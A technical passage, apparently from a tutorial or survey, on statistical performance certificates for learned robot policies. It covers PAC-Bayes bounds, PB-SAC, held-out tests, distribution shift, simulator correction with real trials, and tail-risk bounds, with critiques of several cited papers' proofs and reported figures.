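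An engineer who tests k candidates can give each an equal share of δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing any data, the engineer can assign each network a probability p, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and then test that network at pδ. Hoeffding's margin becomes

√( (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A network that seemed likely beforehand gets a tight bound and a surprising one gets a loose bound.

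Weights are continuous, so any exact setting of them has probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore use two distributions over networks. The engineer fixes the prior P before seeing the data and may choose the posterior Q afterwards, in any way at all. The price is the KL divergence between them:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over networks θ drawn from Q.

It is zero if Q and P are the same. If Q puts all its probability on one network that had prior probability p, it is ln(1/p), as in the formula above.

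Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe a general theorem that yields most bounds of this kind. One standard version, written for returns in [0,1], gives the floor

L(Q) = X̄(Q) − √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where X̄(Q) is the average return over the n data points and over networks drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, this floor holds for every Q at once.

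The proof starts with a single network, for which exp(2ng²) has an expected value of at most 2√n, where g is the gap between the network's average and expected return. Averaging exp(2ng²) over the prior P leaves that limit unchanged, because P doesn't depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P is therefore at most 2√n/δ. The average of 2ng² over Q is at most the logarithm of that average plus KL(Q‖P). This holds for every Q at once, so the engineer can search for the best Q on the same data without breaking the guarantee.

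Network size matters because every weight that moves during training adds to the KL divergence. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions around the initial and the trained weights, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. The KL divergence is then half the sum of the squared movements, measured in units of σ. If each of the walker's 5,700 weights moves by 0.1σ, the KL divergence is 28.5, and 600 data points give a margin of 0.17. If each moves by a full σ, the divergence is 2,850 and the margin is 1.5, which is vacuous for returns between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.1 would then take about 143,000 data points. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) reports that bounds for deep classifiers were also often vacuous, guaranteeing only an error below 200 per cent.

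A larger σ reduces the KL divergence, but the floor applies to networks drawn at random from Q, so the policy then has to work with noisier weights. The floor doesn't strictly cover the central network run without noise.

Engineers usually reduce a large KL divergence by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Q may still depend on all of the data. If they set Q equal to this prior, the KL divergence is zero and the bound amounts to a held-out test. Its margin for 600 data points is 0.076, somewhat wider than the 0.050 from Hoeffding's inequality.

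### Robots in new environments

An engineer can test any number of classifiers on the same stored image, but can't replay a stored rollout with a different policy, because different actions lead to different situations. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) avoids this problem by using environments as the data points. An environment can be a field of obstacles, a pattern of wind gusts or an object to grasp. With a simulator, the engineer can run any network in every training environment and record a cost between 0 and 1. If the environments are independent draws from one distribution, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies regardless of how long each run is.

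Majumdar and colleagues trained their policies by minimizing the bound, so a change to the weights helps only if it lowers the cost by more than it widens the margin. Minimizing the bound over a finite list of policies is a convex problem that a computer can solve exactly, but for neural networks they used gradient descent.

| Robot | Training data | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 1,000 environments | 87.9% |
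| Simulated arm grasping objects, controlled by a neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 simulated environments | 88.6% |

The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights through new obstacle courses. Alone, these flights would certify a success rate of only 72 per cent at δ = 0.05. They are consistent with the certificate but provide little evidence on whether its 88.6 per cent carries over from the simulator to the real drone.

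A preliminary version of this work appeared in 2018. Majumdar and colleagues described the extended version as the first attempt to give such guarantees for learned robot policies with continuous actions and rich sensors. Farid and Majumdar (2021) later applied PAC-Bayes bounds to systems that learn how to learn new tasks. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu and colleagues (2022) combined the bounds with shielding, in which a backup policy overrides dangerous actions.

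These certificates suit problems in which environments are scarce but simulations are easy to run. A robotics group with 2,000 scanned objects can't easily obtain 2,000 more, so it has a reason to train and certify on the same ones. Someone training a walker in a simulator has no such reason, because they can draw unlimited new starting postures.

### Why long runs made earlier bounds vacuous

Other researchers tried to certify policies from recorded steps and got much worse results. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) trace these results to the Bellman error, which is the difference between a predicted value and the sum of the reward and the next step's predicted value. Fard and colleagues bounded this error in 2011 and converted that bound into one on the value.

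The conversion greatly increases the amount of data needed. As with fitted Q-evaluation, an error of ε per step can become ε/(1 − γ) in the value, where γ is the discount. To keep the final error fixed, the one-step error must be multiplied by 1 − γ, which takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples. The values also range up to 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies the number of samples by another 1/(1 − γ)². The number of samples therefore grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99.

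Zitouni and colleagues bound the discounted return directly and reduce this growth to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at the same discount. If no reward exceeds R and the data consist of T rollouts of H steps, their margin is

R · √( (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) · τ · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

The new quantity τ is based on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the robot's state no longer depends noticeably on where the run started. If the mixing time is short, good and bad luck at different steps of a run tend to cancel, so the average return is more reliable than one would expect from its range.

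The table applies the formula to 100 rollouts of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. The discounted return is therefore at most 100.

| KL divergence | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 100 | Each rollout counted as one data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 26 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 45 | 225 | 224 |

*Margins below the average discounted return, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

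A margin of 2.6 would be excellent, but one of 225 is vacuous. The last column uses the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound from the start of this section, which needs no mixing time because separate rollouts are independent. Once τ reaches about 100, the new formula is barely better than the ordinary bound. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from fast mixing, and the certificate is only as reliable as the estimate of τ.

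### PB-SAC: computing the floor during training

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to predict future reward. In their version, PB-SAC, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the current policy's weights. Every 20,000 training steps the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the central network for 100 rollouts of 500 steps.
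2. It estimates the mixing time and divides the rollouts into two parts.
3. On the first part, it adjusts the centre and spread of Q to raise the floor. It evaluates other networks from Q on these rollouts with importance weights.
4. On the second part, it computes the certified floor.
5. It freezes the policy while the value networks adapt to the new posterior.

Without step 5, performance fell after each update and then slowly recovered. Between updates, the algorithm also explores by drawing several networks from Q and taking the action that the value network rates highest.

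The tests covered HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2D in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a million training steps each and δ = 0.1. The policies had two hidden layers of 256 units. PB-SAC's returns were competitive with ordinary SAC's on all four robots. The floors rose as the policies improved, and on HalfCheetah they became informative within 100,000 steps. PB-SAC did better than SAC on a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, so the posterior also seems to help with exploration.

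If every rollout runs to its full length, each certificate update uses 50,000 simulation steps, 2.5 times as many as the training between updates. The curves compare the floor with the average return in the rollouts, so they show the width of the margin but don't test its coverage.

Discounting makes the task easier, but it gives little weight to later falls, which may matter to an operator. At γ = 0.99, a walker that earns a steady reward and falls at step 300, after 2.4 seconds, collects 95 per cent of the discounted return of one that never falls. A policy can therefore have a high certified lower bound on its discounted return and still fall often.

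### Weak points in the PB-SAC certificate

PB-SAC estimates the mixing time from how quickly rewards within a run stop being correlated. An estimate that is too high only loosens the floor, but one that is too low may make it false, as Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge. As a precaution, they also check the correlation of other signals and keep the highest estimate so far. On HalfCheetah, training still worked and the certificates remained meaningful when they set the mixing time by hand to values from 1 to 1,000.

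The value of 1 should not count as evidence of tightness. In their appendix, τ is the smallest value of

τ(ε) · ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))²,

where τ(ε) is the number of steps until two different starting points lead to nearly the same distribution, within ε. The number of steps is at least 1 and the squared factor is at least 4, so τ can't be below 4. Zitouni and colleagues note that τ = 1 corresponds to a different inequality, for independent data. With a KL divergence of 10, the smallest margin that their theorem allows in the example is therefore 5.2, not 2.6.

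τ can also be underestimated when the starting state affects the whole run, because rewards within the run may still look uncorrelated. Suppose half of a walker's starting postures lead to an immediate fall and the other half to a perfect run, so the discounted return is either 0 or 100. The walker stays down or upright for the whole run, so the true τ is far higher than the value of 4 that might be inferred from small fluctuations that die out in a few steps. For a fixed policy with a KL divergence of zero, 100 rollouts and τ = 4 give a margin of 2.6. The average return exceeds its expected value by more than that in about 31 per cent of experiments, whereas δ = 0.05 allows only 5 per cent. A policy that rarely falls can also take a very long time to "mix" if a fall ends the run.

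Zitouni and colleagues prove that capping large importance weights keeps the floor valid because capping, like truncation, can only lower the estimate. The proof doesn't cover their implementation, which standardizes the logarithms of the weights and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This can raise the estimate. If every rollout had a true weight of 0.01, capping would leave the weights unchanged, but rescaling would produce the plain average return, which is a hundred times the correct estimate.

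The proof also assumes too small a limit on how much changing one step can affect the weighted return. The limit shrinks with the discount, and at step 400 it is less than 2 per cent of one reward. This is correct for an unweighted return, where the change affects only the reward at that step. In a weighted return, a different action at step 400 also changes the weight of the whole rollout, and if the network being evaluated is very unlikely to take that action, the rollout's contribution almost disappears. The theorem's margin is therefore too small for weighted returns in general. The error may be minor while the networks in Q behave almost identically, but the certificate does not check this.

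PB-SAC regularly moves the prior towards the current posterior, initially covering 99 per cent of the distance between their centres, which keeps the KL divergence small. A certificate would be invalid if the rollouts used to compute it had already influenced the prior, but PB-SAC uses fresh rollouts for each certificate, so the prior depends only on earlier data. With an update every 20,000 steps, a run produces 50 certificates. At δ = 0.1, up to five of them may be false on average, so an engineer who picks the best one needs a smaller δ.

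The KL term in step 4 is unnecessary, because the algorithm chooses Q without the second part of the rollouts, which makes that part held-out data. In the example with τ = 4 and a KL divergence of 10, dropping the term would halve the margin, from 5.2 to 2.6. An engineer could also run the central network on fresh rollouts and apply Hoeffding's inequality to whole returns. This method needs no importance weights and no assumption about mixing, and with 100 rollouts its margin would be 12 points out of 100.

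### Certifying a predictor of the return

Tasdighi and colleagues certify a network that predicts a frozen policy's discounted return from the robot's current situation. Their certificates bound the network's average squared error, not the policy's performance, so the bound could be very low even for a policy that makes a walking robot fall immediately in every run.

They trained the policies with REDQ, an algorithm that uses ten value networks, on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2D. For each robot, they trained five policies and saved each one after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. They used 100 validation episodes to train and certify each predictor, and another 100 test episodes to measure its true error. They allowed an error probability of 0.01 for estimating averages over random networks, in addition to δ = 0.025.

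The recursive bound divides the validation episodes into parts, here of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes. The first part trains a rough predictor, which becomes the prior for the next, and so on. If L_t is the expected error of the predictor at stage t, then

L_t = (L_t − ½L_(t−1)) + ½L_(t−1).

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the difference in brackets, and half of the previous stage's bound limits the remaining term. The difference is easy to bound tightly if successive predictors are similar. After six stages, the first and loosest bound contributes only 1/32 of its value to the final bound. Each stage also estimates its error from all the episodes in its own part of the data and later parts, so little data is wasted.

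According to the main text, deeper recursion generally gives tighter bounds, and on Humanoid the six-stage version is as tight as the simpler versions are with twice the data. The detailed results are less favourable to deeper recursion. The table shows the average certified error for each robot's five fully trained policies.

| Robot | Prior fixed without data | Prior trained on half the data | Six-stage recursion | Test error of the six-stage predictor |
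|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| Hopper | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.054 |
| Humanoid | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.089 |
| Walker2D | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.046 |

Recursion improved on a prior fixed without data, but training the prior once on half the data did as well or better, giving the lower bound for 55 of the 75 saved policies. On Hopper after 100,000 steps, three of the five six-stage bounds exceeded 1, and the worst was 2.85. The detailed results also list the last stage's bound without the half carried over from earlier stages. These partial bounds match the advantage described in the main text, with large gains on Humanoid and Hopper and hardly any on HalfCheetah, so the figures may show them instead of the complete bounds.

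The bounds are on squared errors, so they look smaller than the prediction errors they allow. If the scale is the square of the largest return, a certified squared error of 0.076 for Walker2D allows a typical prediction error of 28 per cent of that return. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same 100 validation returns, would give a lower bound on the walker's average return that is 0.14 below the observed average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

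A more serious problem is that the PAC-Bayes bound requires independent data points, but the predictor learns from many situations in each episode. Tasdighi and colleagues reduce the correlation by keeping only every third situation for Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2D, and every fifth for Ant and HalfCheetah. In Walker2D, three steps last 0.024 seconds, and at γ = 0.99 the return from one retained situation includes 97 per cent of the return from the next, so the two returns are far from independent.

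The effect on the bound can be large. If all 100 episodes lasted 1,000 steps, keeping every third situation would leave about 33,000 data points. With an observed error of 0.05, and a KL divergence and confidence term that add up to 100, this type of bound would certify an error of at most 0.07. With only the 100 episodes as independent data points, it would certify at most 0.71. The correct bound depends on how much information the situations in one episode add, which thinning doesn't measure. The predictors' test errors were well below their certificates, and for fully trained policies the two were strongly correlated, so the certificates are useful indicators, but their stated confidence isn't rigorous.

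### When a held-out test does as well

The formulas show how small a held-out test can be and still match a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 rollouts that satisfy the conditions of both methods. The PAC-Bayes bound uses all of them for training and certification. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin from m held-out rollouts, where at δ = 0.05

m = 1,000 × 3.0 / (KL(Q‖P) + 7.1).

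| KL divergence | PAC-Bayes margin, all 1,000 rollouts | Held-out rollouts with the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 419 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 175 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 3 |

With a KL divergence of 100, the PAC-Bayes bound is better only if training on 1,000 rollouts instead of 972 noticeably improves the policy. A deep network trained from scratch typically has a much larger KL divergence, which puts the PAC-Bayes bound at an even greater disadvantage.

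Very small data sets are the best case for PAC-Bayes because every example matters to training. Foong and colleagues tested this on simple classification problems with 30 or 60 examples each. They tuned the learning algorithm and the bound together on 80,000 practice problems, then measured the results on 1,024 new ones at δ = 0.1. The tuned PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common formula for held-out data. The exact binomial bound was tighter than both when it used 60 per cent of the data as a test set.

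Part of the difference comes from the proof technique. If a classifier makes one error on 18 held-out examples, the exact bound certifies an error rate of at most 20 per cent, the Chernoff bound 24 per cent, and the standard PAC-Bayes formula 35 per cent, even with a KL divergence of zero. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the general theorem can, on average, be tighter than the standard formula with its extra term in √n removed. When Q equals P, that limit is the Chernoff bound, so bounds from the theorem can't reduce to the exact bound.

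However, the classifier with the best certificate had about double the true error of the one trained with PAC-Bayes, which had learned from all the examples. Someone who has to prove that a requirement is met should prefer the held-out test here, while someone who mainly wants good performance might accept the weaker PAC-Bayes guarantee.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses far larger networks. It certifies the error rate of language models that decide whether an answer is safe. The five main models have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Training leaves those parameters unchanged and adds a small correction, called an adaptor. The prior gives each possible adaptor a probability that halves with every bit needed to describe it, so each bit adds roughly 0.69 to the bound's complexity term.

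Standard adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, and their certificates were vacuous even with 300,567 examples. The most compressed version can describe a change to an eight-billion-parameter model in about 80 bits, which gives a complexity term of about 55 in the bound. This term depends on how complicated the change is and hardly at all on the size of the underlying model. The most compressed version's certificates were informative on every data set. For a one-billion-parameter judge trained on 792 examples, the certified error was 39 per cent and the test error was 20 per cent. With 300,567 examples, the certified error was 22.6 per cent and the test error was 21.3 per cent.

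Even so, when Lamb and colleagues varied the share of data they set aside, the held-out bound needed only a small share to roughly match or beat the PAC-Bayes bound. On the two smallest data sets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10 per cent, or roughly 80 and 130 examples. On a set of 28,984, about 1 per cent was enough. On the largest set, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other. The PAC-Bayes bound was much tighter, by up to 0.27, only when the held-out part was very small.

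Compression also made the adaptors less accurate, whereas a held-out test can certify them uncompressed. On the largest data set, the compressed adaptors' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of standard adaptors, which had test errors of 14 to 15 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would certify the standard adaptors at below 17 per cent error using about 3,000 held-out examples, assuming that training on 1 per cent less data made no difference. The certificates for the compressed adaptors ranged from 16.9 to 22.6 per cent.

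The same approach could work for a robot whose existing policy needs only a small adjustment. If the engineer describes the change to the robot's network in 80 bits and can evaluate every version on the same 1,000 simulated environments, the PAC-Bayes margin is 0.18. Holding out about 50 of those environments gives the same margin, leaves 950 for training, and doesn't limit how much of the network can change.

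## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Users of a certificate usually receive a number, a value of δ and the name of a method. The number can be misleading if the method is wrong more often than δ allows, if conditions have changed since the test, if the rollouts came from a simulator, or if the user cares about something other than the average.

### Measuring how often the bound is wrong

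The most direct way to test a method is to run it in a simulator, where the engineer can closely measure the policy's true performance, J(π). The engineer runs the whole procedure, from collecting data and training the policy to computing the floor L, then runs the policy for another 100,000 rollouts to estimate J(π) to within about 0.004. The engineer repeats this many times, and the fraction of repetitions in which L exceeds J(π) estimates the method's error rate.

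To support δ = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs at least 59 repetitions without an error. A method that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 5.1 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁸) of making no errors in 58 repetitions, and a 4.8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of making none in 59. This is the same binomial bound used for failure rates, with false floors counted as failures. The 30 error-free trials of HC-RLHF were enough only because its δ was 0.1.

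A valid method with a tight bound will often miss this standard, because its error rate is close to the permitted 5 per cent. A method with a true error rate of 4 per cent has only a 9 per cent chance of completing 59 repetitions without an error, and showing that its rate is below 5 per cent takes about 2,700 repetitions. One or two errors in 59 repetitions are therefore no reason to reject a method, but seven are, because a valid method produces seven or more less than 3 per cent of the time.

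An error rate far below δ means the bound needs more rollouts than necessary. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the engineer applies Hoeffding's inequality to 600 rollouts. The floor is 0.05 below the average, about six standard errors, so it will be false roughly once in two billion repetitions. A bound with a 5 per cent error rate would reach the same margin with about 45 rollouts. The empirical Bernstein bound keeps the strict guarantee and needs about 390.

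The engineer should count how often the certified lower bound exceeds the policy's true performance. Counting bad releases instead can miss a faulty test, because there may be few of them when the candidate policies are good. The test problem should also include rare failures if the real robot has them, because these make Student's t bound unreliable.

Training a large network 59 times may require too much compute. One compromise is to repeat the full procedure with a small network, which can reveal test data leaking into training, and to repeat only the safety test with the large one. Running that test 59 times, with 600 rollouts each time, takes 35,400 rollouts.

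### Allowing for changed conditions

A method can pass this test and still give a false lower bound on performance after conditions change. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

If the engineer can limit the size of the change, a simple correction is available. Suppose the distribution of rollouts shifts by at most ε in total variation, so that no event becomes more than ε likelier or less likely. Old and new rollouts can then be paired so that the two are identical in all but a share ε of the pairs. In those pairs the return can fall from 1 to 0 at worst, so the mean falls by at most ε:

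J_new(π) ≥ L − ε.

Suppose the walker has a certified lower bound of 0.70 and must reach 0.6. At a new site, 8 per cent of its runs will be on wet floors, which the test never included, and the rest will be as before. The corrected lower bound is 0.62, so the walker meets the requirement however badly it performs on wet floors. If 12 per cent of the runs were on wet floors, the bound would be 0.58 and the certificate would no longer be enough.

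The same subtraction works for prediction intervals. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves this with the pairing argument and tests it on a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on much harder science questions. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds a term for the size of the calibration set. With 90 per cent nominal coverage, a shift of 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, its theorem guarantees about 81 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence.

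In practice, ε is hard to determine. Prinster and colleagues say that the difficulty of evaluating such distances, especially in high-dimensional spaces, has held back the use of conformal methods under shift. An ordinary change can also make ε very large. In *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a severe lighting change cut the best policy's success rate on a simulated grasping task from 80 to 15 per cent. That shift was at least 0.65 in total variation, and subtracting 0.65 from any floor would leave almost nothing. By contrast, a tiny constant error in one sensor changes every recorded rollout, so ε is 1 even if the robot walks just as well.

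Other measures of distance can give less pessimistic corrections. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1, together with the mean and variance of the loss. Suppose a policy fails in 5 per cent of runs and conditions shift by at most 0.1 in Hellinger distance. The paper's formula limits the new failure rate to 12.9 per cent, before any allowance for sampling error. A shift of that size can be as large as 0.14 in total variation, so adding ε to the original failure rate would give a limit of 19.1 per cent. The method treats the model as a black box and requires only that losses be bounded, so it works for networks of any size. The paper's experiments gave the first informative certificates of this kind for large image classifiers.

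Neither correction depends on how sensitive the policy is to the particular change. On another task, Xu and colleagues compared two policies that succeeded in 85 and 79 per cent of trials in normal light. Under severe lighting, one succeeded in 83 per cent and the other in 11 per cent.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) makes the penalty depend on the controller. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance ρ, which is roughly how far disturbances such as gusts have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. If the cost changes by at most S for each unit change in the disturbance, the expected cost rises by at most Sρ. With an average shift of 0.2 metres per second, the penalty is 0.02 for a controller with S = 0.1 and 0.4 for one with S = 2. Herceg and Antunes can compute limits on S for linear systems, but this is much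 harder for a deep network. S may also be very large for a walker, because the cost jumps when the walker falls.

Updating the policy also changes the conditions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a safety threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and adds an offset for the difference between them. A certificate for the old weights therefore doesn't cover the new ones without such an offset or a new test.

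After release, the operator can watch for signs that the certificate no longer holds. If the certified failure rate is at most 5 per cent and the robot fails in four of its first 20 runs, the conditions have probably changed, because four or more failures would occur less than 2 per cent of the time at the certified rate.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A floor computed from simulated rollouts applies to performance in the simulator. Learned simulators, which generate video of what the robot would see, can overestimate or underestimate real performance. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared such models with a conventional physics simulator and found that earlier ones showed completed grasps where the grasp had failed. Their estimates of success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for DreamTrue's own model. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy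 Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones, while *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained models tend to underestimate performance.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the error with a small number of real trials. The engineer draws many test environments at random, simulates all of them, and also runs the real robot in n of them. The estimate is

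(average simulated return) + (average of real minus simulated return over the n pairs).

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real returns average 0.05 less than the simulated returns they are paired with, the estimate is 0.75. A poor simulator doesn't bias this estimate, and the same is true of the DR-PPI method of Mandyam and colleagues, which starts from logged data. To get a floor, the engineer can compute separate lower bounds for the average paired difference and the simulated average, using about nine tenths of δ for the first and the rest for the second, and add them.

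The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With unlimited simulation and the best weighting, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between real and simulated results, so a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81 per cent of real trials, 0.6 saves 36 per cent and 0.3 saves 9 per cent. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, and *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a self-driving car and a four-legged robot.

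| Study and task | Paired trials | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues: diffusion policy | 60 | 0.70 | just over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues: general-purpose policy π₀, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | just over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues: π₀, three easy starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Luo and colleagues: distance to the nearest car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
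| Luo and colleagues: four-legged robot following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

*For the diffusion policy, each real "trial" is the average of five runs with one object.*

In the third row, π₀ nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few exceptions. The difference between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so the correction only added noise.

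For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one. The correlation rose to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, so its variance fell by only 6 per cent, equivalent to adding about a dozen real trials. The paper reports a reduction of 38 per cent, which appears to leave out the training pairs.

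The 83 per cent saving for the car also needs caution, because the intervals Luo and colleagues use have no strict guarantee in small samples. Their method, control variates, multiplies the simulated results by a coefficient estimated from the data. Badithela and colleagues checked the coverage of such intervals on artificial data with a known mean, 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97. As the number of simulations grew towards 10,000, coverage fell below the target at the larger values of δ, where the intervals were narrower than those of the strict method. At δ = 0.01 they were narrower and still valid, but a user can't tell from the interval alone which case applies. The strict method maintained its coverage throughout, which is partly why its savings are smaller.

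Testing the correction only a few times can also make it look better than it is. Xu and colleagues estimated the success rate of a policy called π₀.₅ from three separate sets of 20 paired trials and 1,000 simulations. The real trials alone gave 75, 55 and 75 per cent, and the corrected estimates were 70, 66 and 71. The rate over 300 real trials was 65 per cent. The standard deviation fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points, but the corrected estimates probably agreed this closely by luck. The simulator disagreed with the real robot in 19 of the 60 pairs. With that much disagreement, corrected estimates from 20 pairs should have a standard deviation of about 12 points, slightly more than the 10 expected from real trials alone.

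A simulator that ranks policies well may still predict single trials poorly. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies with 100 hours of computing on one type of GPU, but a certificate requires the simulator to predict which trials one particular policy will fail. If another network judges success from the generated video, its mistakes must be checked against real trials too. *Physical AI* recommends pairing simulated trials with real ones to detect both kinds of error, and describes one validation that used more than 1,600 real trials.

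The paired environments must also come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, so they took the additional simulated objects from a different collection. In the second row of the table, π₀ scored 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. That difference lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. The correction can't remove this error, which is about as large as the standard error of 60 real trials.

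Ruling out rare failures still takes many real trials, even when each is paired with a simulated one. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 60 pairs, the upper bound on how often they disagree is still 4.9 per cent at δ = 0.05. A reader should therefore reject a certified failure rate of 0.1 per cent based on 60 real trials and a million simulated ones.

### When the average is the wrong quantity

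An average can hide poor performance in some conditions as well as rare disasters. If a fifth of a robot's runs are at night, and it succeeds in every daytime run but only 75 per cent of night runs, its overall success rate is still 95 per cent. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest looking at operating conditions separately, and name measures of the worst outcomes as future work. An operator who needs a lower bound on the success rate in each condition needs separate rollouts for each, so five conditions take roughly five times as many.

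The engineer can certify a quantile to bound how bad an individual run is likely to be. The 5 per cent quantile is the return that 95 per cent of runs reach or exceed. The lowest of 59 independent returns is a valid floor for it at δ = 0.05. This floor is wrong only if all 59 returns lie above the quantile, which has a probability of at most 4.8 per cent. With 1,000 rollouts, the engineer can use the 39th lowest return, which is usually a much higher floor. For the 1 per cent quantile, the lowest return is a valid floor only with at least 299 rollouts.

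A quantile does not measure how low the runs below it score. The earlier walker, which scores 0.9 in 98 per cent of its runs and 0 in the rest, has a mean return of 0.882 and a 5 per cent quantile of 0.9, so neither figure reflects the falls much. Its conditional value-at-risk, the average of its worst 5 per cent of runs, is much lower, at 0.54.

To bound that average, the engineer fixes a level c before the test and measures how far each return R falls short of it. If U is an upper bound on the mean of max(c − R, 0), then the average of the worst share α of runs is at least

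c − U/α.

With c = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the true mean shortfall is 0.018, and the formula gives 0.9 − 0.018/0.05 = 0.54, which is correct. Dividing by α also multiplies the sampling error by 20. For this walker, an empirical Bernstein margin of 0.1 requires about 125 rollouts for the mean and about 7,500 for the worst 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 48,000 for the worst 5 per cent. A smaller α requires even more rollouts, because fewer of them contain information about the tail.

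A lower bound on the mean return is not enough if a histogram of the returns has a second cluster near zero, or if the operator could not accept the lowest returns in it.

### What a certificate should report

These checks are possible only if the certificate includes enough detail:

- Quantity: what the bound limits, such as a mean, a success rate or a quantile, with the length of a run and any cap on the returns.
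- Data source: fresh rollouts, logs or simulations, how many independent rollouts there were, who or what chose the starting conditions, and how many real trials checked a simulator.
- Bound: the formula, the observed average beside the certified value, and whether the guarantee is strict or approximate.
- δ: the error probability for this bound, and for all the bounds together if there are several.
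- Number of policies tested: every policy that anyone evaluated on the test data, including those that failed.
- Refusals: earlier failed attempts, and how often the procedure refuses when someone repeats it.
- Assumptions: everything the data can't confirm, such as unchanged conditions, a limit on ε, correct action probabilities or an accurate value network. Steier advises checking these before applying any guarantee, and warns that using a theorem about linear models with arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence.
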